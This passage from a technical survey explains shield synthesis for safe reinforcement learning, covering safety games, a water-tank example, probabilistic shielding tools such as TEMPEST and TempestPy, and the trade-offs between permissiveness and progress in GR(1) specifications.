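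Relaxing the margin of a whole formula would also relax its safety part, because the robustness of a conjunction is the smallest of its margins. A robot that may miss its goal by 1.6 metres could then also drive 1.6 metres into a wall. The safety part therefore needs its own constraint, $\rho^{\text{safe}} > 0$, and only the task constraint is relaxed, to $\rho^{\text{task}} > -\varepsilon$. If several goals compete, the designer must also decide which to relax first. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) ranks them, so that no gain on a lower goal can justify a larger violation of a higher one. *Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair* (2026) looks for Pareto-optimal repairs, in which relaxing one requirement less would mean relaxing another more.

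## Building a shield from a safety game

A receding-horizon planner chooses every action itself, whereas a shield leaves the choice to another controller and changes that choice only when necessary. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced shields for computer hardware, and Alshiekh and colleagues adapted them to reinforcement learning. In both cases a program computes the shield in advance by solving a safety game.

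### Shields for hardware designs

Some hardware designs are too complex to verify, and others contain parts whose suppliers do not disclose the source code. Bloem and colleagues attach a shield to such a design. The shield reads the design's inputs and outputs, and when an output would violate one of a few critical properties, the shield replaces it in the same time step. Earlier enforcement methods stop the program or delay its actions until they are certain to be safe, but a circuit has to produce an output at every step.

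Bloem and colleagues use the example of a controller for the traffic lights where a farm road crosses a highway. The two lights must never be green together, both must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for at least one step before green switches from one road to the other. A shield that always shows red on both roads satisfies all three properties but never lets any cars cross. Bloem and colleagues therefore require minimum interference as well as correctness. The shield may deviate from the controller's output only if a violation is otherwise unavoidable, and then as little as possible.

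After correcting one output, the shield must determine whether the next is a new violation. Suppose the farm road has green and the design wrongly turns the highway green too. The shield can show red on both roads, or green on the farm road alone. If the design's next output is green for the highway alone, it is legal after red on both roads but illegal after green on the farm road. The shield tracks every state that a permitted output would have led to, and counts a new violation only if the next output is illegal in all of them. Red on both roads is the better correction here, because the shield can then pass on the next output unchanged.

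A shield is $k$-stabilizing if it deviates from the design's output for at most $k$ steps in a row after a violation. If the design violates a property again during this recovery, the shield still enforces the properties but no longer limits its deviations. For some properties no finite $k$ is enough. Suppose a design must output A forever or B forever, and its first output is C. If the shield replaces C with A, the design may output B from then on, and the shield has to override it at every later step. Replacing C with B can fail in the same way.

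Because the shield tracks sets of possible states, the time to compute it can grow exponentially with the number of states in the specification automaton. The traffic-light shield took a fraction of a second to compute, had 41 logic gates and five memory elements, and corrected both bugs that Bloem and colleagues had planted in a controller. They also computed shields for a bus arbiter, the circuit that decides which component of a chip may use a shared connection. This took 0.1 seconds for a specification with 12 states and 242 seconds for one with 18. Three of the nine sets of properties they tried gave no result within an hour. One of those three had only 12 states, but it had more than twice as many output signals as the 12-state specification that took 0.1 seconds.

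### From a specification to a list of permitted actions

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) explain in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a learner has to try new actions to gather information. It therefore needs protection during training as well as afterwards. The hardware shield is not enough, because it has no model of what its outputs cause, so any input may follow any output. In the example of the car at the cliff, the environment could put the car over the edge at the next step whatever the shield did, so no shield could exist. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore add an abstraction of the environment and construct the shield in five steps.

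1. A program translates the safety property into a specification automaton with states $Q$, of which those in $F$ are safe. At each step the automaton reads a label $l$, which contains the safety-relevant part of the environment's state, and an action $a$.
2. The designer supplies the abstraction as another automaton, with states $Q_M$ and safe states $F_M$, that reads the same labels and actions. The real environment must never drive it out of $F_M$.
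3. The two automata run side by side and form the product game, whose states are pairs $g = (q, q_M)$. In each round the environment chooses a label, the controller chooses an action, and the game moves to $\delta(g, l, a)$.
4. The program computes the winning region $W$ of this game by eliminating losing states.
5. In state $g$ with label $l$, the shield permits the actions whose successor stays in the winning region:

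$$\lambda(g, l) = \{\, a : \delta(g, l, a) \in W \,\}.$$

The shield updates its state with the action the environment executes, and the learner observes the result of that same action, so the shield no longer has to work out which output a faulty design should have given. The game is also independent of the learner and the reward, so the learner may be a deep network that reads images while the game contains only what matters for safety.

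The elimination in step 4 starts from the game's safe states, which are

$$F^g = (F \times Q_M) \;\cup\; \big(Q \times (Q_M \setminus F_M)\big).$$

The part after the union sign contains the states that contradict the abstraction, and they count as won for the controller even if the specification automaton is in its error state. Otherwise the environment could win by doing something impossible. In a model of a water tank, for example, it could report a half-full tank and then an empty one a second later. No controller can prevent such a report, so every state would be losing. A GR(1) specification treats a broken assumption the same way. The drawback is that once a real observation contradicts the abstraction during operation, the game counts as permanently won, and the shield permits every action from then on.

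### A water tank with a slow valve

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the construction with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second, and when it is closed, nothing does. Between 0 and 1 litres per second flow out at all times. The tank must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. In LTL the rule for closing is

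$$G\big((\textit{open} \wedge X\,\textit{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\textit{close} \wedge XXX\,\textit{close})\big),$$

and the rule for opening is its mirror image. The learner's task is to save energy. The heater's consumption depends on the water level in a way that nobody has told the learner.

The specification automaton needs six safe states, one for each combination of the valve's setting (open or closed) and how much longer it must keep that setting (two seconds, one second or none). The abstraction has 100 states, one for each litre of water level, so the product has $6 \cdot 100 = 600$ states. Merging all violations of the specification into one error state and all contradictions of the abstraction into one won state brings the total to 602.

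With the valve open, the level rises by between $1 - 1 = 0$ and $2 - 0 = 2$ litres per second. With the valve closed, it falls by at most 1 litre per second. Opening the valve commits the controller to three seconds of inflow, which may raise the level by 6 litres. From level 93 the tank reaches at most 99, but from level 94 it may reach 100 before the valve is allowed to close. Closing the valve commits the controller to three seconds without inflow, which may lower the level by 3 litres. From level 4 at least 1 litre remains, but from level 3 the tank may be empty before the valve is allowed to open.

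These two calculations give the shield's limits at 93 and 4. The same arithmetic gives the levels at which the valve can no longer keep its setting.

| Valve, free to change | The shield blocks | At levels | Worst case at the first blocked level |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed | opening | above 93 | $94 + 3 \cdot 2 = 100$ |
| open | closing | below 4 | $3 - 3 \cdot 1 = 0$ |
| open | staying open | above 97 | $98 + 2 = 100$ |
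| closed | staying closed | below 2 | $1 - 1 = 0$ |

The shield has to act early because it cannot switch the valve while the valve is committed. With 2 litres left and a valve that must stay closed for two more seconds, the only legal action may empty the tank. Nine of the states with a level from 1 to 99 are losing, and in all nine the valve is committed to the wrong setting. If a monitor waited until the tank was nearly empty, the system would often already be in one of these states.

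The shield is slightly stricter than the formula. A tank with 3.5 litres could lose 3 litres and still not be dry, but the specification automaton treats any level below 1 litre as a violation, so the shield also blocks closing at 3.5 litres.

### Offering safe actions or replacing unsafe ones

A preemptive shield acts before the learner and gives it the list $\lambda(g,l)$ to choose from. This has the same effect as removing the unsafe actions from the Markov decision process. The learner must be able to handle a list that changes from step to step.

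A post-posed shield acts after the learner. It passes on a safe action unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with a safe one. The learner needs no information about the shield, so this version also works for a trained policy that no longer changes. By default the replacement is an arbitrary safe action, which may be poor for the task. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the learner submit a ranking $(a^1, \dots, a^k)$ of candidate actions. The shield executes the first safe action in the ranking and chooses one itself only if all $k$ are unsafe.

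When the shield replaces an action, the environment returns a reward for the executed action. The learner also needs a value for the action it proposed, and there are two ways to assign one. Suppose the car at $(6,2)$ proposes to accelerate, the shield makes it hold its speed instead, and the reward is 2.

- With a punishment, the learner records 2 for holding the speed and a negative number, say $-1$, for accelerating. It learns to avoid the unsafe action without ever having carried it out.
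- Without a punishment, the learner records 2 for both. Accelerating becomes another name for holding the speed in this state, and the final policy may go on proposing it.

In both cases, the shield has to stay in place after training, because even punishing unsafe actions does not guarantee that the final policy avoids them. Both methods also work when the learner proposes a ranking of actions, and this speeds up learning. If all $k$ ranked actions are unsafe, the learner can update $k+1$ values after a single step, one for each proposed action and one for the executed action.

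### Why the shield is correct and minimal

The proof of correctness assumes that the game starts in the winning region $W$ and that the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. Suppose the game is in a state $g \in W$ and the environment shows the label $l$. Some action must keep the game in $W$, because otherwise the environment could win from $g$ by showing $l$, and $g$ would not be in $W$. The list $\lambda(g,l)$ is therefore never empty, and every action in it leads to a state in $W$. By induction, the whole run stays in $W$, which is a subset of $F^g$. The abstraction never leaves $F_M$, so membership in $F^g$ means that the specification automaton is in $F$ at every step, and the run satisfies the safety property. The same argument holds for a post-posed shield, since it executes only actions from the list.

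This proof does not depend on how the learner chooses actions, so the property holds from the first step of training, even if the learner is untrained or chooses at random.

Minimal interference means that a shield blocks an action only if safety could not be guaranteed after it. Suppose the shield blocks $a$ in state $g$. Then $\delta(g,l,a)$ lies outside $W$, so the environment has a strategy that forces a violation within $i$ steps, for some $i$, using only behaviour that the abstraction allows. Alshiekh and colleagues construct a second Markov decision process, in which every next observation that the abstraction allows is equally likely. This process is consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far. If at most $m$ observations are possible at each step, the one that the environment's strategy requires has probability at least $1/m$. After action $a$, a violation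 therefore occurs with probability at least $m^{-i}$, whatever the learner does. The shield cannot distinguish this process from the real one, so a shield that permitted $a$ could not guarantee safety.

For example, if the valve in the water tank closes at level 3, the constructed process lets the level fall by one litre or stay the same each second, with equal probability. The tank then runs dry during the three seconds with probability $1/8$, and no later action can prevent this without breaking the rule for the valve.

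The shield is minimal only relative to its abstraction. If the real outflow never exceeds half a litre per second, closing at level 3 is harmless, but the shield keeps blocking it until someone refines the abstraction.

### When learning still converges

The environment and the shield together form a new Markov decision process, in which each state pairs an environment state with a shield state. Any algorithm that converges on every Markov decision process therefore converges on this one. Alshiekh and colleagues need two conditions for this argument.

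If the shield has memory, the learner must observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. A learner that sees only the water level cannot tell whether the valve is free to close, because that depends on history. At level 50, the same proposal sometimes closes the valve and sometimes has no effect. If the property concerns single states and the current label determines the state of the abstraction, the shield needs no memory, and observing the environment is enough. The car at the cliff is such a case, because its distance and speed determine which actions are safe.

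The rule for choosing replacements must also stay fixed during training. When a ranking contains no safe action, the shield may choose at random, with probabilities that depend on the ranking and on both states. But if those probabilities changed, the transition probabilities of the process the learner interacts with would change too.

By this argument, adding a shield preserves any convergence guarantee the learning algorithm already has. Tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for each state-action pair, converges under standard conditions. Learning with deep networks has no such guarantee in general, with or without a shield.

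*RECREG* (2026) relaxes the requirement of a fixed shield with a lemma on Q-learning under a shield that changes during training. Under the paper's assumptions, the learned values converge with probability 1 to those under the correct shield if the learner visits every state-action pair infinitely often and its step sizes $\alpha_t$ satisfy $\sum_t \alpha_t = \infty$ and $\sum_t \alpha_t^2 < \infty$.

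Convergence alone does not show that the resulting policy is good, since a shield that permits only one action per state leaves nothing to learn. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a perfect shield, meaning one that guarantees safety and is as permissive as possible, does not reduce the long-run performance a safe policy can achieve. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum under such a shield is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy, as long as the same shield stays in place when the policy is used. This is because a policy that is certain to stay safe never takes an action that leaves the winning region, so the shield never blocks it. The result no longer holds if the abstraction is too coarse. For example, the shield for the imprecise car rules out every policy that drives through $(5,3)$, including safe ones.

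### The experiments of 2018

Alshiekh and colleagues published their method at a conference in 2018, after a longer preprint in 2017. The table gives the preprint's experiments, all in simulation.

| Task | Safety property | Time to compute the shield | Learning with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9 × 9 grid | no crash into a wall, no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s | no violations, faster learning |
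| Robot on a 15 × 9 grid | no crash into a wall or a moving opponent | 0.6 s | no violations, best path in one of four versions |
| Car driving round a block | no crash into a wall | 2 s | no crashes, faster learning |
| Seaquest, an Atari game | rules for when a submarine may or must surface | not given | no violations, unchanged score |
| Water tank | no overflow, no dry tank, valve settings held for three seconds | under 1 s | optimal policy reached much sooner |

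The robot used tabular Q-learning and had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. On the smaller grid, Alshiekh and colleagues compared a robot with a shield, one with an ordinary penalty, and one with a large penalty for unsafe actions, which is a common alternative to shielding. The robot with the large penalty violated the rules while it learned and never reached the reward of the other two. On the larger grid, they varied the length of the ranking and the use of punishments. After 100 episodes, only the learner with rankings of three actions and no punishment had found the best path. This result does not contradict the convergence argument, which concerns infinitely long training, but it shows that the shield settings matter in practice.

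In each step, the car moved 3 pixels and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. A deep Q-network chose its heading from its position and direction. The shield received only the sides on which a wall was closer than 60 pixels. This was enough to react in time, because a car heading straight for a wall needs 12 steps to turn parallel to it and gets about 23 pixels closer during the turn. Without a shield, the car was still crashing at the end of training.

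In Seaquest, the submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, but it may not surface while it has enough oxygen and has picked up no divers. The network's only input was the screen, but the shield read depth, oxygen and the number of divers directly from the simulator. On a real vehicle, those values would have to come from sensors, and the guarantee would depend on the sensors' accuracy. The conference version replaced Seaquest with a simplified Pac-Man on an 18 × 5 grid. Alshiekh and colleagues computed a shield for this game in under 7 seconds, and the shielded player cleared the maze from the first episode.

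In some of these tasks, learning may be faster with the shield because a crash sends the unshielded car back to the start, while the shielded car carries on and gathers more experience of the route. In the grid-world tasks, the abstraction described the environment exactly, so the results show that the construction works on small models but not how well it would work with a coarse or mistaken abstraction.

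### Tools for computing shields

The original construction guards against every possible outcome, however unlikely. TEMPEST, a program by Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues (2021), can also take probabilities into account. It extends Storm, a model checker that computes the probabilities of events in a model. For each action, TEMPEST computes a safety value, the highest probability of staying safe for the next $k$ steps after taking it. The shield blocks actions whose value is below a fixed threshold $\gamma$, or below a fraction $\lambda$ of the best value in that state. If every action's value is below $\gamma$, the fixed threshold blocks them all, but the relative threshold always allows the safest action.

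Pranger and colleagues tested TEMPEST on a warehouse robot that must not collide with other robots. They used a horizon of 14 steps and $\lambda = 0.9$, on models with between 5,184 and 186,624 states. Like any short lookahead, a shield with a fixed horizon can permit an action that makes a later collision unavoidable. TEMPEST can also compute shields for performance. In the warehouse, one of these makes the robot take a detour when waiting for a blocked corridor would reduce performance too much.

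Grids extend the construction to continuous states. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) divides the state space into equal boxes and solves the safety game on them. The tool simulates the system from regularly spaced points in each box to find which boxes an action can lead to. With four points per dimension, a two-dimensional box requires 16 simulations for each action. This method works for systems whose reachable states no algorithm can compute exactly, but the simulations may miss an outcome, leaving the abstraction incomplete. The shield may then permit an unsafe action. Brorholt and colleagues therefore check the result with further statistical tests, which provide evidence of safety but not proof.

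In the running example, a player has to keep a ball bouncing and can hit it only when it is at least four metres above the ground. A fine grid makes the shield more precise but takes up a lot of memory. Neighbouring boxes often permit the same actions, so the tool merges them into larger ones and stores the result as a decision tree that permits exactly the same actions as the original table.

Few reinforcement learning researchers have used shields so far. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) explain that existing tools do not fit into the usual Python programs and that modeling the environment requires expertise in formal methods. Their library TempestPy addresses the integration problem by connecting TEMPEST to Gymnasium, a standard Python interface for learning environments, so that a user can add a preemptive or post-posed shield in a few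 lines of code. The user supplies a model, a safety property, a threshold $\delta$ and a function that translates observations into states of the model.

TempestPy computes the risk of each action, which is the probability of a violation if the controller takes this action and then behaves as safely as possible:

$$\textit{risk}(s, a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\; p_{\min}(s').$$

Here $p_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from $s'$. The shield permits actions with a risk of at most $\delta$, and if there are none, it permits the least risky ones. For an unlimited horizon and $\delta = 0$, this gives the same shield as the safety game. A positive threshold limits the risk of each action, not of the whole run. If an action causes an accident with probability 0.01 and otherwise leads back to a safe state, a shield with $\delta = 0.01$ permits it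 every time, so the risk accumulates as it did for the car at $(5,3)$.

The new version of TEMPEST also computes reliable risk values for games that combine chance with an opponent. The 2021 version approximated these values step by step. Such an approximation can stop while the estimated risk is still too low, so the shield permits an action it should block. The new algorithms prevent this error.

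To reduce the work of modelling, Pranger and Könighofer created MiniGridSafe, a collection of grid worlds with slippery tiles, unreliable controls and moving adversaries. It generates the shield's model automatically from the environment. In one world, the agent has to cross slippery ground next to lava. Averaged over five runs, agents shielded with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. Without a shield, the agent eventually earned reasonable rewards but kept falling in. In another world, an adversary tries to catch the agent. With $\delta = 0$, the shielded agent soon learned to reach its goal, whereas the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary.

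For environments outside this collection, the user still has to write the model. TempestPy also stores every state of the model individually, which limits it to small state spaces. Pranger and Könighofer plan to switch to symbolic methods, which represent large sets of states by formulas.

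## What the planner and the shield have in common

The planner of Wongpiromsarn and colleagues keeps the system in states that satisfy its condition $\Phi$, and a shield keeps the system in the winning region of its safety game. For the car at the cliff, these two sets are the same. In general, $\Phi$ covers only part of the winning region, because designers choose it cautiously and because the planner must also make progress.

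### Why every state that satisfies $\Phi$ is safe

The safety game for a GR(1) specification keeps only the specification's safety rules. In each round, the environment makes a move that $\rho_e$ allows, and the controller responds. The controller loses as soon as a response violates $\rho_s$. The game ignores the progress guarantees $G F J^s_i$ and the fairness assumptions $G F J^e_k$.

Suppose that every short-horizon specification $\Psi^i_j$ is realizable, and that after any finite run under the controller's strategy the environment can still meet its fairness assumptions. Then every state that satisfies $\Phi$ lies in the winning region of the safety game. Neither founding paper states this result, but it follows from their definitions by a short derivation.

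A state $\nu$ that satisfies $\Phi$ lies in some $W^i_j$, because the planner's sets cover all states, so some strategy solves $\Psi^i_j$ from $\nu$. If this strategy broke $\rho_s$ at some step although the environment had obeyed $\rho_e$ until then, the environment could continue in a way that obeys $\rho_e$ forever and makes every $J^e_k$ true infinitely often. The left side of $\Psi^i_j$ would then be true, but the right side would be false because it contains $G\rho_s$. This contradicts the fact that the strategy solves $\Psi^i_j$. So the strategy obeys $\rho_s$ for as long as the environment obeys $\rho_e$, and therefore wins the safety game from $\nu$. The right side also contains $G\,\Phi$, so by the same argument the strategy keeps $\Phi$ true.

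Without the condition on fairness, the result can fail. Suppose the car at the cliff can permanently close a barrier across a footpath, and the specification assumes that pedestrians use the path infinitely often. From $(3,3)$ the car cannot avoid going over the edge. But if it closes the barrier first, the assumption is false and the whole formula is true, so $\Phi$ could include $(3,3)$. Bloem and colleagues rule this out by reading the implication arrow strictly, so that the controller must not break $\rho_s$ before the environment has broken $\rho_e$. The result then holds without the fairness condition.

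The strict reading protects only safety. A controller can still avoid its progress guarantees by keeping the environment from meeting its fairness assumptions, as the car does when it stops in cell 4 in the left-turn example. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* reports such a strategy from the synthesis tool slugs, in which a robot parks forever in a maze corner that a moving obstacle is assumed to keep visiting. The paper's algorithm accepts only strategies under which the environment can still meet its fairness assumptions after every finite run. Its running time is quadratic in the number of states, as for ordinary GR(1) synthesis.

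### Building a shield from $\Phi$

A designer who already has $\Phi$ can use it as a shield. The shield permits an action if the step satisfies $\rho_s$ and the next state satisfies $\Phi$. At least one such action always exists, because the strategy for $\Psi^i_j$ provides one. The shielded run therefore satisfies the safety rules forever.

This shield may block more than necessary. For the precise car with the progress property $G F(v=0)$, the terminal set "$v \le 1$ and $d \ge 1$" is also a valid $\Phi$, and a shield built from it never permits speed 2. The planner doesn't need a larger $\Phi$ to do its task, but every state missing from a shield's $\Phi$ reduces the learner's freedom.

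The whole winning region, on the other hand, may be too large to serve as $\Phi$. In the example with the base, the corridor, the garden and the cellar, no place is dangerous, so all four belong to the winning region of the safety game. But a robot in the cellar can never return to its base, so $\Phi$ has to exclude the cellar. Since Theorem 1 applies to any starting state that satisfies $\Phi$, the sets are nested as follows:

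$$\{\nu : \nu \text{ satisfies } \Phi\} \;\subseteq\; \mathrm{Win}_{\mathrm{GR(1)}} \;\subseteq\; \mathrm{Win}_{\mathrm{safe}} .$$

The middle set contains the states from which the controller can meet the whole specification, including progress. It is also the largest possible $\Phi$, because the division into short problems that always works takes exactly this set as $\Phi$. The second inclusion needs the same fairness condition as before.

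In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues build their shield from the middle set. Their shield would stop the robot from dropping into the cellar, which an ordinary safety shield permits. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) applies the same principle to an agent that must reach a goal and avoid certain states but cannot observe its state exactly. The shield tracks every state the agent might be in and permits an action only if the agent is certain to remain in a winning region.

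### One strategy or a set of actions

A GR(1) solver normally returns a single strategy, which fixes the next move even where several would work. Georgescu and colleagues compare such a strategy with a shield, using the example of a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, and the specification assumes that the two never occur together. The strategy in their example runs the pump only when the water is high. The shield also lets it run when there is neither high water nor methane, so a learned controller can pump when prices are low.

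Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015) take an intermediate approach in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*. They synthesise a strategy for the whole specification, as a planner would, but it may permit several actions in each situation. They call such a strategy permissive if it meets the specification and includes every winning strategy that works without memory. They then remove the actions it doesn't permit from the game, and a robot learns which of the remaining actions earn the most reward. The robot doesn't know the reward function in advance, but every policy it can learn satisfies the specification.

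In the first experiment, two robots take turns moving on a square grid. The learning robot must avoid collisions and earns a reward of 1 whenever the two stand diagonally next to each other. Rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per move, so no policy can earn more than 10. If the robot needs at least $k$ moves to reach a diagonal position, the limit is $10 \cdot 0.9^k$. On a 4 × 4 grid, the learned values were 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29, which are exactly the limits for $k$ from 0 to 3. On a 10 × 10 grid, the restricted game had 19,440 states. Computing the permissive strategy took 300 seconds, and learning took 772 seconds and 15.6 million iterations.

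Ufuk Topcu co-wrote the 2010 planning paper, the paper by Wen and colleagues, and the 2017 shielding paper. Rüdiger Ehlers co-wrote the last two, and Roderick Bloem, who co-wrote the shielding paper, had earlier worked on the GR(1) algorithm that the planner uses. In the shielding paper, Alshiekh and colleagues discuss both earlier papers. They write that the method of Wen and colleagues does not work with function approximation, which rules out deep networks. The computation it needs also depends on the whole system, whereas a shield needs only the specification and a very abstract model of what matters for safety. However, the method of Wen and colleagues can enforce progress, which a shield cannot do.

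### Why a safe robot may wait forever

The car in cell 8 is waiting to turn left after the oncoming vehicle has passed. Waiting is safe, so a safety shield permits it at every step. If the learned controller is rewarded for saving fuel, it may never complete the turn. A shield built from $\mathrm{Win}_{\mathrm{GR(1)}}$ also permits this, because the car could still turn after each wait. As Georgescu and colleagues point out, their shield keeps progress achievable from every state the agent visits but does not force the agent to make progress.

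No shield can permit everything except waiting forever. For every number $n$, the strategy "wait $n$ steps, then turn" meets the specification. A most permissive shield would have to allow all of these strategies, so after any number of waits it would have to allow one more. It would then also allow the car to wait forever, which violates the specification.

*Permissive strategies* (Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, 2002) compares strategies by the sets of runs they allow, and its proof extends the argument to every game with a progress condition. If a losing infinite run stays among the winning states, the controller can follow it for any finite time and then switch to a winning strategy. A single strategy that allowed all the resulting runs would allow every finite beginning of the losing run, and therefore the losing run itself. The paper concludes that a most permissive strategy exists only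 if every infinite run through the winning states is winning, in which case the game is really a safety game.

The car at the cliff, with its requirement $G F(v=0)$, is such a case. Because the road is finite, a car that stays safe must eventually come to rest for good, so every safe run also satisfies the progress property. This is why $\Phi$ could equal the whole winning region. On an endless road, some safe runs would violate the progress property.

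Other definitions of permissiveness avoid the problem by giving each strategy a numerical score. *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (2011) uses the average number or weight of the transitions a strategy blocks. A strategy with the best score may still exclude some harmless delays.

### What a deadline costs the learner

A shield cannot allow every finite delay, so it has to set a limit, which Bernet and colleagues do with counters. For a single progress guarantee $G F J$, let $n$ be the number of states in which $J$ is false. The counter rises by one on each visit to such a state and returns to 0 when $J$ holds. The controller loses if the counter exceeds $n$. This is a safety game, so it has a most permissive strategy.

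Every winning strategy that works without memory stays within the limit $n$. Such a strategy permits the same moves each time the run returns to a state. If it allowed the run to visit a state twice without $J$ becoming true in between, the environment could repeat that loop forever. So each of the $n$ states occurs at most once between consecutive visits to $J$. More complicated specifications need several counters, and the resulting safety game can be exponentially larger than the original.

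A fixed number of time steps would not work for the left turn, because the oncoming vehicle may block the junction for any finite time. The counters also handle this case, because for a specification $G F J^e \rightarrow G F J^s$ the construction counts only steps at which $J^e$ holds and $J^s$ does not. The car's counter therefore rises only while the oncoming vehicle is in cell 6 and the car has not reached cell 9, and it stays unchanged for as long as the vehicle blocks cell 4.

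Wen and colleagues measured the disadvantage of imposing deadlines. On a 3 × 3 grid, their robot also had to visit one of two corners repeatedly. It first learned within a permissive strategy that had no memory, and then within one that used counters to limit the number of moves between visits.

| Largest counter value | Reward reached | Learning time |
|---|---|---|
| no counter, strategy without memory | 5.74 | 9.9 s |
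| 4 | 8.09 | 9.7 s |
| 6 | 8.87 | 16.0 s |
| 8 | 9.24 | 27.3 s |
| 10 | 9.46 | 41.5 s |
| 14 | 9.70 | 83.9 s |
| 20 | 9.86 | 275.9 s |

The numbers follow a simple rule. For a largest counter value $c$, the reward equals

$$10 - \frac{0.9^{c}}{1 - 0.9^{c}}$$

to all four published decimals. A robot would earn this amount if it collected the full reward except on one move in every $c$. The strategy without memory fits the formula with $c = 2$, as if the robot had to give up every second reward. Its low score shows how much a synthesised strategy can restrict a learner even when it includes every memoryless solution. The loss shrinks quickly as the deadline grows but never reaches zero, and the learner has to distinguish more states. With a limit of 20, it needed 5.34 million iterations, compared with 190,000 for a limit of 4.

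A shield built from $\Phi$ can also limit the learner's time in control instead of the time between visits. It lets the learned controller choose freely for, say, 100 steps. The planner then takes over and runs its short-horizon strategies until the next progress guarantee holds. The planner can start from any state where the learner stops, because $\Phi$ is true there, and by Theorem 1 it needs only finitely many steps if the environment assumptions hold. The learner then gets another 100 steps. Every guarantee holds infinitely often, but the learner has no influence on how the planner reaches it.

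### Making progress more likely after each delay

A shield can also push a learned policy towards progress gradually. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, do this for policies that assign a probability to each action. Their shield uses a strategy template, a set of local rules from which a controller can construct infinitely many winning strategies. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) proves that a program can compute such a template for every parity game, a class general enough to express any LTL specification. The template contains three kinds of rules:

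- The controller must never take an unsafe action.
- It may take a co-live action only finitely often.
- If it keeps returning to the states of a live group, it must take one of the group's actions again and again.

If the policy gives action $a$ the probability $\mu(a)$, the shield replaces it with the weight

$$\mu''(a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a \text{ is unsafe},\\ \mu(a) - \gamma\, n_a & \text{if } a \text{ is co-live},\\ \mu(a) + \gamma\, n_H & \text{if } a \text{ belongs to the live group } H, \end{cases}$$

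and leaves all other actions unchanged. Here $n_a$ is the number of times the controller has taken $a$, and $n_H$ is the number of times it has visited the group's states since it last took one of the group's actions. The parameter $\gamma$, which has nothing to do with the discount factor, determines how hard the shield pushes. The shield then sets negative weights to zero, rescales the rest so that they add up to 1, removes every action whose probability is at most a small threshold $\theta$, and rescales again.

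Suppose the car in cell 8 waits with probability 0.99 and drives on with probability 0.01, and driving on is the only action in its live group. After $n$ waits, the probability of driving on is

$$\frac{0.01 + \gamma n}{1 + \gamma n}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$, this is about 50 per cent after 10 waits and 91 per cent after 100. With $\gamma = 0.01$, reaching the same values takes ten times as many waits. The threshold eventually makes progress certain, because the shield then removes the option of waiting. If $\theta = 0.005$, this happens after 1,970 waits for $\gamma = 0.1$ and after 19,700 for $\gamma = 0.01$. So this shield also imposes a deadline, as the result of Bernet and colleagues requires, but the learned policy usually makes progress long before it.

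A smaller $\gamma$ leaves the policy more freedom. Anand and colleagues prove that, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, small enough values of $\gamma$ and $\theta$ keep the discounted reward within $\varepsilon$ of the unshielded policy's, provided the specification is achievable from every state. This is plausible because late rewards add little to the discounted total, so a shield that intervenes late reduces it only slightly. For the long-run average reward, they get arbitrarily close to the optimum if every winning state is reachable from every other. Otherwise, a required visit could permanently cut the robot off from its best source of reward.

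The parameter $\gamma$ can change during operation. A robot can keep $\gamma$ low while it works and raise it when the battery runs down, so that it heads for the charger sooner. In the simulation by Anand and colleagues, a robot collects rewards on a grid and must keep visiting certain cells. The user can adjust $\gamma$, put up walls and add new goals while the simulation runs. The program merges the template for a new goal with the existing template, and the guarantee still holds if the robot can meet all the goals together from its current state.

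### Why progress needs a more precise model

Discussing the planning paper, Alshiekh and colleagues object that such methods need a "faithful, yet precise enough" abstraction of the physical system. Such an abstraction is difficult to obtain and makes synthesis computationally demanding. The driving experiments support the objection, since a single unit of two-lane road required 242 vehicle states.

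The shield can use a coarser model mainly because it guarantees less. A coarser model may allow outcomes that never occur in reality, which make a safety shield more cautious but can make progress impossible to guarantee. The model of the water tank, for example, is precise enough to prevent overflow, but a requirement that the level fall to 50 litres again and again is unrealizable. The model allows the outflow to be zero forever, so a tank at 60 litres might stay there even with the valve closed. In a real house somebody eventually uses hot water, but the model has to include this as a fairness assumption before a planner can rely on it.

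A shield that enforces progress therefore loses part of this advantage. Anand and colleagues need the exact graph of possible transitions, but not their probabilities. To work with a coarser model, their shield would need one that overestimates the set of possible outcomes when checking safety and underestimates it when checking progress. They leave building such models to future work.

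## Computing a shield during operation

A shield that guards only safety can use a coarse model, but even that model becomes large when several agents share a space. A robot and four other vehicles moving among 250 positions have $250^5$ possible arrangements, about $10^{12}$. A shield computed in advance must cover every arrangement in which the robot has a choice. Online shielding covers only the robot's next decision, and the computation runs while the robot travels to the point where it must decide. This computation covers a limited number of future steps and usually works with probabilities, so its guarantee is weaker than that of a safety game.

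### Scoring actions by their risk

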